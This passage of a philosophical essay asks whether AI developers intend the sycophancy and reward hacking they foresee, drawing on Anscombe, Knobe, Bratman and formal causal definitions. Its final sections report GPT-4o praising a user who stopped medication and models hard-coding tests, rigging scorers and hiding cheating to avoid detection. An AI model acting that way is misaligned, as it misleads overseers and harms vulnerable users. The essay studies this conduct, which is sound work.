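Chisholm's principle implies that a developer who intends a model to help its users, and foresees that it will flatter them, intends the model to help and flatter them. Premise 2 requires the developer to intend the flattery itself, so the defender also needs a rule that anyone who intends two things together intends each of them. Someone who intends to buy bread and milk certainly intends to buy milk, but that shopper has a reason to want milk, whereas the developer's intention includes flattery only because it accompanies the help. If the rule applied even in cases like the developer's, Chisholm's principle would lead to the same conclusions as Sidgwick's definition and have the same problems.

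A laptop fan hums as it cools, but humming is not part of its function, because a silent fan would not be defective. The same reasoning counts against saying that the model's function is to help and flatter just because it does both.

Boyle and Sullivan also reject Chisholm's principle. They note that earlier writers, including J. L. Austin and Anthony Kenny, had given examples that could count against it. Their own counterexample adds a person who struggles against the effect he foresees. We can imagine a waiter with shaking hands who has to carry a full tray across the room. He knows he will spill something, and he concentrates all the way on keeping the tray level. Chisholm's principle implies that he intends to deliver the drinks and spill some of them, even though he is trying not to spill any.

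Developers who work to reduce a flaw but release the model with some of it left, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 and its goblins, are in a similar position to the waiter. A defender of premise 2 can again reply that such developers have not really accepted the flaw. But that reply does not apply to Eleazar, who as far as the story goes did not try to avoid being crushed.

### Anscombe on what we know and what we choose

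The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, the best-known critic of Sidgwick's definition, thought it had helped to ruin English moral philosophy. In a passage quoted in Cavanaugh's *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (2015), she blames Sidgwick for denying any difference between foreseen and intended consequences "as far as responsibility is concerned". She believed this denial led to consequentialism, a word she coined in the same passage for the kind of moral theory she was attacking. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, replies that she misunderstood the history of utilitarianism. Bentham had indeed counted foreseen consequences as obliquely intentional long before Sidgwick.

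Anscombe was partly worried about absolute prohibitions. Cavanaugh explains this worry with a story by Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller, comes to a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Jim knows that all twenty will die if he refuses. If we intend whatever we foresee, then Jim intends to have innocent people killed whether he shoots or refuses, and a rule against intentionally killing the innocent cannot guide him. Anscombe's answer was that a person who refuses is not a murderer if the deaths are neither his aim nor his chosen means.

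This will not persuade everyone, because many people think that Jim should shoot, and some reject absolute prohibitions. Even so, it would be strange to describe Jim as intending twenty deaths when he refuses to cause one. *War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961) also gives an example that doesn't depend on any view about killing. Anscombe imagines going to prison rather than doing something she thinks wrong, and losing her job as a result. She writes that no reasonable person would call incidental consequences like this loss intentional "just because I knew they must happen". The example is useful here because she is certain she will lose her job, and she freely chooses not to keep it by doing what she thinks wrong.

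Foreseeing an effect does not amount to intending it, even when large numbers make the effect certain. Anscombe's *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956), a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings, distinguishes choosing to kill innocent people as a means from doing things that one knows, as a "statistical certainty", will involve their deaths. In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, she says that someone who attacks many munitions factories and dockyards, however carefully, is certain to kill some innocent people, but that this is not murder. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be just as certain that its model will flatter somebody into a bad decision tomorrow, but that certainty comes from the number of users and is very weak evidence of the developer's aims.

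Anscombe distinguished foreseen effects from accidents. Cavanaugh quotes her definition of an intermediate category, the voluntary but not intentional. It covers effects that a person knew beforehand would accompany an intentional action and could have prevented by giving up the action. Theologians have a similar category. In its version of the four conditions, the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* says that a person may "permit" a bad effect without positively willing it, and that people sometimes call such an effect "indirectly voluntary".

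For Anscombe, one sign that an effect is not intentional is that the person rejects the question "Why?" when asked for a purpose. A bulb's maker can say what the hot filament is for, but can only give a physical explanation of the warmth in the room. A developer might likewise explain a model's flattery by describing the raters and the reward signals, without naming any purpose for it.

Tolerated effects fit Anscombe's intermediate category well. They are voluntary, and a maker can't disown them. Her definition mentions only giving up the action, whereas a developer could often reduce the flattery by releasing the model later. The flattery still fits the category, because a later release is a different action with different drawbacks, and the developer may prefer the earlier one for reasons unrelated to flattery. Having an alternative makes the developer's choice easier to criticise, but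 it doesn't give the flattery a purpose.

Anscombe was equally critical of people who abused the distinction. She complained that since the seventeenth century many philosophers and theologians had treated intention as an inner act that a person can perform at will. On that view, anyone could make an action lawful by "directing" their intention, which in practice meant telling themselves what they really meant to be doing. Anscombe replied that it is "nonsense to pretend that you do not intend" the means you take to your end. One of her examples of the abuse is the doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he is only trying to avoid dismissal. But holding the ladder is how the servant keeps his job, so he intends to hold it, whatever he tells himself.

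Rejecting premise 2 therefore does not let developers easily deny that they intended an effect. If a company rewarded flattery because flattered users come back, it would intend the flattery, even if it said it cared only about revenue. OpenAI's statement that the effects of its GPT-4o update "were not intended" is some evidence about what the company was trying to do, but issuing the statement doesn't make it true. In some hard cases, an effect is so close to the chosen means that it is difficult to say whether the person intends it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

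### The chairman who did not care

The examples so far have mostly involved people who regret the effect or act for good reasons. Premise 2 may look more plausible for someone who doesn't care about the effect. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested what ordinary people say about such a person.

Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will also help the environment. In both stories the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can, and he tells the vice-president to start the programme. The predicted effect then happens.

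Knobe asked participants whether the chairman had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. Of those who read about harm, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe gave 42 other people a military version to check that the result was not peculiar to companies and pollution. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says that he cares only about capturing it. In one story, the order puts the soldiers in the line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. In the first case, 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In the second, 70% said that he did not intentionally save them.

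Both samples were small, but Feltz's overview, *The Knobe Effect*, lists replications of the result with many other stories, in different cultures and with people of different ages. The result also changed some specialists' minds. Knobe had earlier argued, with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to produce it. The philosopher Alfred Mele had claimed that it is always wrong to describe a side effect as intentional, but he withdrew the claim after reading an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

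The chairman tolerates the harm in nearly the sense that matters for AI developers. He foresees it, could avoid it by giving up some profit, has no use for it and lets it happen. He is more callous than a developer who regrets a flaw and tries to reduce it, so if he doesn't intend the harm he accepts, the developer is unlikely to intend the flaw. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, so his case might reasonably count as evidence that accepting an effect means intending it.

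The chairman who helps the environment knows just as much as the other chairman and cares just as little. If knowingly accepting an effect were enough for intending it, he would intend to help, and people should have said that he helped intentionally, but most said he did not. Premise 2 does not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so the experiment as a whole counts against it, even if we take people's answers at face value.

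Restricting the premise to bad effects gives strange results for artifacts. Suppose a toy company uses a cheap plastic that gives off a smell, and the managers know this but don't care. The restricted premise would make giving off the smell one of the toy's functions if parents hated it, but only a side effect if they liked it, even though the managers' attitude would be the same in both cases.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

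Knobe suggested that people may judge whether the two chairmen acted intentionally differently because they are more willing to blame than to praise. Across both experiments, participants gave the person who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and the person who caused a benefit only 1.4 out of 6 for praise. These ratings correlated with their answers about intentional action (r = 0.53).

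Gilbert Harman had made a similar observation in 1976, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. One does it to save five other workmen, and the other does it to save a rare wildflower. Many people would say the person who saved the wildflower intended the workman's death, while the person who saved the five only foresaw it. Yet the death plays the same part in both plans, since neither requires it. We think one choice was worse than the other, and that may be affecting how we describe what each person intended.

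If so, we should be careful how we describe AI companies. Two people could agree about everything a company knew and did, but disagree about whether it intended its model to flatter, because one of them is angrier about the flattery. Even if that anger is justified, it isn't further evidence about the company's state of mind, and we need such evidence to apply a theory that derives functions from intentions.

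In *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), Knobe reports four further experiments and concludes that judgments of good and bad play some role in the ordinary concept of intentional action, so he does not think people are simply making a mistake. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, to whom he replies in a later paper, accept his findings about how people talk but question what those findings show about the concept. Neither position gives the argument from acceptance much support. If moral judgment is part of the concept, "intentionally" describes more than what was in the chairman's mind, and if moral judgment distorts people's answers, those answers are poor evidence about what he intended.

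Richard Holton has suggested another explanation, which the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports. A person who knowingly violates a norm violates it intentionally, but a person complies with a norm intentionally only if they are trying to comply. The chairman who harms the environment is knowingly violating a norm against doing so, while the chairman who helps it is not trying to comply with one. This explains the difference without attributing an aim to either chairman.

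Holton's explanation fits AI developers rather well. OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy, so if the company knowingly released a sycophantic model, people could fairly say that it intentionally broke its own standard. But that standard describes how the model is supposed to behave, so it would be odd to treat breaking it as proof that flattery is part of what the model is for.

A defender of premise 2 would still have to get from "he did it intentionally" to "he intended it". That inference is much less secure for side effects than for what a person is trying to do, such as starting a car. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), observes that if he starts his car intentionally, it seems plausible that he intends to start it. But as Knobe notes, Bratman's own analysis allows people to bring about some side effects intentionally, even though those effects are neither their ends nor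 means to their ends. Bratman also proposes tests for when a person intends an effect, based on how the person plans and acts.

Knobe asked people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he intended to harm it. Someone can answer yes to Knobe's question and consistently say that the chairman intended only to make money. We often use "not intentionally" as an excuse, and the chairman doesn't deserve one. People may refuse to say that he harmed the environment unintentionally because they don't want to excuse him.

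This looser sense of "intentionally" does not fit premise 1. Neander and Artiga tie an artifact's function to what someone makes, keeps or uses it for, and the chairman did not act for the sake of the environmental harm. To connect with premise 1, premise 2 would have to mean that anyone who knowingly accepts an effect intends it directly, in Bentham's sense, so that the prospect of producing it helped persuade them to act. The narrower version of premise 1 also requires an intention that people use the artifact for the effect.

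As a general claim about direct intention, premise 2 is false. Being crushed was not Eleazar's reason for attacking the elephant, and causing pollution was not the chairman's reason for starting the programme. A particular developer may still have directly intended a flaw that it later said it had merely accepted. Showing this would require evidence that the prospect of the flaw was one of the developer's reasons for training the model as it did, choosing that version over another, or releasing it.

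## Tests that separate intended effects from tolerated ones

People who act for the sake of an effect usually plan differently from people who merely expect it. Suppose two people each plan a loud party that they expect will annoy the family next door, but only one wants to annoy them. If the family goes on holiday that week, the spiteful host has a reason to change the date and the other host does not. Bratman's tests for intention rely on differences like this. Researchers in computer science and cognitive science have also proposed testing whether a person would still prefer the same act if the effect were going to happen anyway.

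### Bratman's three marks of intention

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as parts of plans that people have not finished working out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, built a formal logic for artificial agents around three roles that Bratman gives to intentions:

- A person who intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about.
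- The intention rules out other plans that conflict with it.
- The person keeps track of whether the effect is coming about, and tries again if it is not.

Side effects do not normally play these roles. Bratman gives the example of a marathon runner who expects the race to wear down his sneakers. The runner will think about how to get to the track by 9 a.m., but not about how to wear down his shoes. Getting to the track is not his ultimate goal, but he has to be there to run. The race would go just as well if his shoes were undamaged at the end.

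Intentions also have to be consistent with each other in a way that desires do not. As Bratman observes, someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both.

Bratman applies his theory to a version of the two bombers, in a passage that Di Nucci quotes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber targets a school, and Strategic Bomber targets a munitions plant next to a school. Suppose a colleague suggests dropping leaflets that would prompt the teachers to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to oppose this because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber can welcome it. If the children leave for some other reason, only Terror Bomber needs a new target.

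We can ask the same questions about a developer whose tests show that its next model will be sycophantic. If the developer intends the sycophancy, somebody has to work out how to produce it, for example by deciding how much weight to give users' ratings or how much praise would start to irritate users. A developer that merely expects sycophancy doesn't have to solve these problems. It may still work hard on sycophancy, but the work will go into measuring and reducing it.

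Suppose an engineer finds a training method that would make the model franker without adding time or expense. A developer that was relying on flattery would have to reject the method, while one that only tolerated flattery could adopt it. We learn much less from a refusal if the method is slow or expensive, because the developer may have refused it to meet a release date or save money rather than to keep the flattery.

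Finally, suppose an update meant to improve the model's arithmetic happens to make it blunter. A developer that had only tolerated the flattery would be pleased, or at least would not try to bring it back. If the developer did try, that would be strong evidence that it intended the flattery, unless it really wanted something that came with the flattery, such as a friendly tone.

Some steps in a plan lack these marks even though the plan cannot succeed without them. In Bratman's example, a skilled basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on that foot, because his plan leaves such details to his skill. Similarly, a developer might plan to train on user ratings without planning anything about the flattery those ratings happen to reward. But companies write down far more of their plans than basketball players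 do, so a company would find it harder to say that an important step was too small to plan.

### Choosing a release with its flaws

A defender of premise 2 could object that the developer not only foresaw the sycophancy but chose it, and therefore intended it. The developer discussed the problem, weighed it against the model's benefits and released the model anyway.

Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, treats this as a puzzle about three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

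- A rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- A rational person who considers an important side effect before choosing an action decides to bring that effect about.
- People intend whatever they decide to do.

Rozeboom keeps the claim about decisions and illustrates it with a father who cannot both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview, but he can't face leaving his child at school, so he treats that as something he predicts rather than decides. Rozeboom thinks this father has not really settled what to do, because a proper decision includes a willingness to accept its downsides, which the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called "deliberate toleration".

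This supports part of the objection, because accepting an effect involves more than foreseeing it. But Rozeboom and Bratman both reject the claim that people intend whatever they decide to do. A decision ends deliberation, whereas an intention guides what the person does next. Once the father has accepted that his child will be left waiting, he has no reason to make sure it happens, and he would be delighted if a neighbour offered to collect the child.

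Castañeda counted what people deliberately tolerate as part of what they intend, which is close to premise 2. Rozeboom suggests that Castañeda was more concerned with what people do intentionally, and people can do something intentionally without intending it.

Rozeboom and Bratman disagree about what keeps a side effect out of a person's intentions. Bratman argues that people have personal policies that conflict with intending certain effects. Rozeboom objects that someone without such a policy might as well intend all the effects they foresee. On Bratman's account, then, a company with no policy against flattery could easily end up intending it. Rozeboom proposes instead that people attach a purpose to each option while they are still considering it, and already intend to take the option for that purpose if they choose it. A company that considers a release in order to sell a useful assistant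 therefore already has an intention that leaves out the flattery, whatever its policies are.

### Asking what would happen if the effect were guaranteed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in terms of a person's beliefs, values and options. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of an act if they would not have done the act had it made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a slightly different definition, in which a person intends an outcome of an act if some other act would be just as good for them were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

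Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The formal definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations describing how they affect one another. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a, meaning the value of its possible results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Let REF(a) be the set of alternatives with which we compare a. The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if and only if O belongs to some set of outcomes O′ that meets two conditions:

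1. EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O′ fixed as under a), where the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in REF(a).
2. No smaller set taken from O′ satisfies this inequality.

In words, if the outcomes in O′ were going to turn out as they would under a, some alternative would be at least as good as a. The second condition excludes from O′ any outcomes that don't contribute to this result.

### Two release decisions

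In two invented cases, a developer can either ship a sycophantic model now or remove the sycophancy first. In Case A, removing it would cause a costly delay. In Case B, removing it would cause no delay, but the sycophancy makes users more likely to keep their subscriptions.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the model | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from sycophancy | −3 | −3 |
| Cost of delay | −5 | 0 |
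| Extra user retention from sycophancy | 0 | 5 |
| **Ship now** | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 |
| **Remove the sycophancy first** | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| **Remove first, but sycophancy happens anyway** | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 | 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 |

The developer prefers to ship in both cases. To apply the test, we imagine that the model would be just as sycophantic even if the developer tried to remove the sycophancy.

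In Case A this makes removal even less attractive. The developer would go through the delay and still get a sycophantic model, so removal scores 2 while shipping still scores 7. The developer therefore does not intend the sycophancy. Removal without any delay would score 10 and beat shipping, so the developer does intend to avoid the delay.

In Case B, guaranteeing the sycophancy raises the score for removal from 10 to 12, equal to the score for shipping. The developer preferred shipping only because it produced a sycophantic model, so the developer intends the sycophancy as a means of keeping users. On Sidgwick's broad view, the developer would intend the sycophancy in both cases, because it foresees that effect in each.

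The verdict in Case A does not depend on whether the developer regrets the harm. Suppose the developer cares as little about the harm as Knobe's chairman and counts it as 0. Shipping then scores 10, and removal scores 5 with or without the guarantee. This developer is more callous but still does not intend the sycophancy.

Real decisions may combine the two cases. If delay subtracts 5 and sycophancy also adds 5 in retention, shipping scores 12 and removal scores 5. Guaranteeing the sycophancy raises removal only to 7, eliminating the delay raises it only to 10, and doing both raises it to 12. Neither reason alone explains the preference for shipping, but together they do, so the developer intends both to avoid the delay and to have the sycophancy.

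The definition refers to sets of outcomes because testing outcomes one at a time can miss intended ones. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither.

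The invented cases also suggest a simpler question, which is whether the developer would remove the flaw if removal were free. When a developer with these options prefers to ship, it intends the sycophancy only if the extra retention is worth more to it than the harm, which here means more than 3. If retention is worth only 2, the developer benefits from the sycophancy but would still choose to remove it for free.

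### What the answer depends on

The definition's results depend on how we describe the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley will stop only if it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends the man's death.

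The same thing happens in Case B. If we treat sycophancy and the harm it causes as separate outcomes, the developer intends to flatter its users but not to harm them. Guaranteeing the harm alone would reduce the score for removal to 7. If we use a single variable for "harmful flattery", the developer intends that. The argument from acceptance needs only the intention to flatter, so the choice of model matters little here, but a critic who accused the developer of intending harm would need to defend the second model.

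Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Likewise, the developer in Case A does not count as intending the model to be useful if the only alternative is releasing an equally useful model later. To identify that intention, we have to compare shipping the model with releasing nothing.

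Ward and colleagues found a different problem in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition identifies the particular result a person intends. It selects the best result the person thinks possible, even if the person cannot influence it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that tries to keep people watching. It does best when a user falls asleep with the app on, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

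The revised definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an act given what the agent observes. It also allows an outcome to be guaranteed in some circumstances and not in others. If the agent follows policy π, the main condition is that for some alternative policy π̂,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with the outcomes Y fixed as under π in circumstances W),

where neither Y nor W includes anything unnecessary. In Case B, some users would keep their subscriptions whether or not the model flattered them. The developer does not intentionally cause those users to stay, but it does intentionally keep the users who would otherwise have left. Ward and colleagues also prove that agents intentionally cause only those outcomes that they believe their decision causes. A developer that had no idea its model was sycophantic could not intend the sycophancy, however profitable it turned out to be.

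Neither formal definition can distinguish two agents who have the same beliefs, values and options. Di Nucci raises this problem for Bratman's bombers. Suppose both pilots believe that destroying the plant and killing the children would each weaken the enemy, and both know they cannot do one without the other. If they also want the same thing, it is unclear where the difference in their intentions comes from. Bratman can answer that intentions are separate states of mind, and that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. One company might therefore build flattery into its plans while another with the same values and beliefs did not, and the formal definitions would treat them alike. This disagreement matters only when a developer has something to gain from the flaw. In Case A, the developer has nothing to gain, so Bratman's marks and the formal definitions all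 imply that it does not intend the sycophancy.

### Inferring a developer's reasons from its conduct

The invented cases are easy to judge because we know exactly what the developer values. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that definitions like these are hard to apply to an AI system without access to its utility function and its model of the world. They are similarly hard to apply to a company, which does not publish a figure for how much it dislikes sycophancy and whose staff may disagree. If the engineers want to remove the flattery and the sales team wants to keep it, there may be no single set of values to put in the table.

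If a company ships a sycophantic model knowing that it could remove the sycophancy without delaying the release or making the model worse in other ways, it probably values the sycophancy more than it minds the harm. If removal would cause a delay that the company minds more than the harm, shipping is much weaker evidence, because the company would ship even if sycophancy brought it no benefit. An outsider therefore needs to know what the company would have lost by choosing an alternative, including any loss of quality from the remedy itself.

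Another test is to change the circumstances and see whether behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues propose a version for AI systems, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They apply it to an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, which suggests that it wasn't going there to get the coin. Nobody can rerun a company's release with the sycophancy guaranteed, but if a cheap remedy becomes available later, we can see whether the company uses it.

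Such changes can mislead if they affect more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have made the subject of the instructions clearer, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, if a company removes sycophancy after a newspaper exposes it, the company may be acting because bad publicity has made the flaw more damaging to it, so the removal is weak evidence of why it shipped the model.

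What a company intended is different from what it would have been willing to do. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only way to weaken the enemy, but the bomber still does not intend to kill the children when he bombs the plant. Likewise, an email showing that executives would have used flattery to keep users if necessary would not show that they were doing so.

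When the evidence is this incomplete, moral judgments can influence people's guesses, as they may have done with Knobe's chairman. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, warns against "backsolving", or deciding whether an action was permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen ones to match. A company's critics could backsolve the formal test by assuming a high value for retention, and its admirers could do so by assuming a costly delay.

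## What AI developers have known and accepted

Premise 3 of the argument from acceptance is that developers have released models knowing and accepting that the models flatter users or reward hack. A release fits this premise only if the model had the flaw, the people who approved the release knew about it, and they went ahead when they could have reduced the flaw or waited. Companies rarely publish what people said in release meetings, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' safety documents, and some comes from reporting and outside testing.

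Developers have known for years that their training methods tend to produce flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic used 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that lava is the only hazard during a volcanic eruption. Models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincingly written answer that affirmed the misconception over a more accurate one. This gave every developer a reason to check its models for flattery. But premise 3 is about particular models, and a developer can know that its training methods tend to produce flattery without knowing that a particular model flatters users.

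### Risks that nobody measured

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the next year it released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work was part of the process for approving a release, so until May 2025 a new version of GPT-4o could pass every required check without anyone measuring how much it flattered people.

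OpenAI did test for some other kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. A company that runs such a test knows more about its model than one that doesn't, even if the result doesn't affect its decision to launch.

The unmeasured updates fit premise 3 poorly. A landlord whose neighbours have mentioned radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses, but who has never tested for it accepts a risk that tenants are breathing radon. That is different from accepting that they are. We might blame this landlord as much as one who knew, particularly if the test is cheap. Someone who avoids a test for fear of the result is even more to blame, but OpenAI's account describes research that had not yet reached the people approving releases, which sounds more like neglect.

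### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began with several changes to ChatGPT that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

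OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** test a model on prepared datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Expert testers** talk to the model to get a sense of how it behaves. Some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
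- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on the harm that malicious users could do with the model's help, so they were unlikely to detect flattery.
- **A/B tests** gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

An OpenAI model had good test results, but some experts had a vague sense that something was wrong with it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the model back, and it went ahead with the launch, citing positive signals from users. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April.

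Users soon noticed the change. Georgetown Law collects reports of ChatGPT endorsing a decision to stop taking medication and praising a deliberately disgusting business idea. When a user described giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

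On this account, OpenAI discounted a warning. The testers' unease was a reason to investigate further, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention. But "slightly off" could describe a model that is too chatty or uses too many exclamation marks, so overruling that complaint does not amount to deciding to tolerate flattery. OpenAI also says it did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If so, the people who approved the update did not foresee how the model would behave.

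Georgetown Law quotes two explanations that OpenAI staff gave afterwards. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. These remarks are compatible with OpenAI's longer account, but they also suggest that employees were still working out what had happened.

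The New York Times published a less favourable account in November 2025. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that employees called the new version HH, and that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because it had performed well on the company's metrics.

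In both accounts, testers had doubts and favourable numbers outweighed them. The accounts differ on how specific the doubts were. If the team had identified the problem as sycophancy and told the decision-makers, then OpenAI released the model knowing roughly what was wrong with it, and the update is a fairly good example for premise 3. If the decision-makers heard only that the tone seemed odd, the update is a poor example. Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can discuss a problem in detail on Slack while the decision-makers at a release meeting hear only a remark about tone.

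It also matters whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a mechanic saw a crack in a plane's wing but the report never reached anyone who could ground the plane, we wouldn't say the airline accepted the crack, though we might say it should have known. Premise 3 requires that the people who made the decision knew about the flaw, or at least were talking to people who did.

Georgetown Law's brief on the episode asks who authorised the release and what internal messages showed about OpenAI's knowledge of sycophancy before 25 April. Lawsuits over ChatGPT may eventually reveal some of the answers. The brief's heading, that OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues", is accurate if it refers to the testers' misgivings, but too strong if it refers to sycophancy, going by OpenAI's account, which the brief quotes.

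### GPT-4o after the rollback

The older version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was less sycophantic, but still more sycophantic than the company wanted. When OpenAI developed GPT-5, it graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal to discourage sycophancy in training. It then compared the models on a fixed set of messages resembling those that users send. OpenAI's system card, which describes the safety testing, reports sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at greater length. In early tests with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for people on the free plan and 75% for paying subscribers.

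OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that they missed the old model, and within days OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. By then the company had measured GPT-4o's sycophancy and had a replacement that flattered people much less, so it could have left the old model switched off as planned.

This decision received much less attention than the April update, but it fits premise 3 better. In April, OpenAI's measurements did not cover sycophancy and it withdrew the model within days of recognising the problem, whereas in August it knew about the flaw before it brought the model back. If users missed GPT-4o partly because it flattered them, OpenAI may have had something to gain from the flaw, but premise 3 is true of the decision either way.

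### Reward hacking in released models

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an early example of a developer reporting reward hacking in a model at release. After several failed attempts to write a general solution, the model sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected answers for the test cases used to check it. Anthropic called this special-casing. Sometimes the model changed the tests instead. It often labelled the special cases in comments, where a programmer reading the code could see them.

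Anthropic found the behaviour by searching training records with an automated classifier, and traced it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It introduced partial mitigations before launch and advised customers on how to detect the behaviour and how to prompt the model to make it less likely.

Anthropic clearly did not accept all of the special-casing, since it worked to reduce it. But it knew that the mitigations were partial and released the model with some of the problem remaining. Developers who take partial measures against a flaw still accept the part they expect to remain, even if they plan to fix it later, provided they could have waited.

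Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hard-coded answers to tests 67% and 69% less often on average than that model had. If Anthropic had treated hard-coding as part of its models' purpose, it would have had no reason to measure the decline or present it as an improvement.

More recent system cards contain much more detail. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists five incidents from tests of dangerous capabilities. In two, the model altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In two others, it used methods it had recognised as unfair, such as administrator access to the correct answers. In the fifth, it replaced a nearly perfect result, which it had obviously obtained by cheating, with a less suspicious one, and its reasoning mentioned avoiding detection.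 Developers with records like these can't plausibly claim not to know that their models sometimes cheat, although five incidents are little evidence of how often they do.

In some cards, developers report that a new model is worse in certain ways than an existing one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it said the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want). But it also reported a few minor regressions and said Sonnet 5 did worse than more capable models in its Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic therefore knew that better behaviour was possible, although it might have been difficult to achieve in a smaller and cheaper model.

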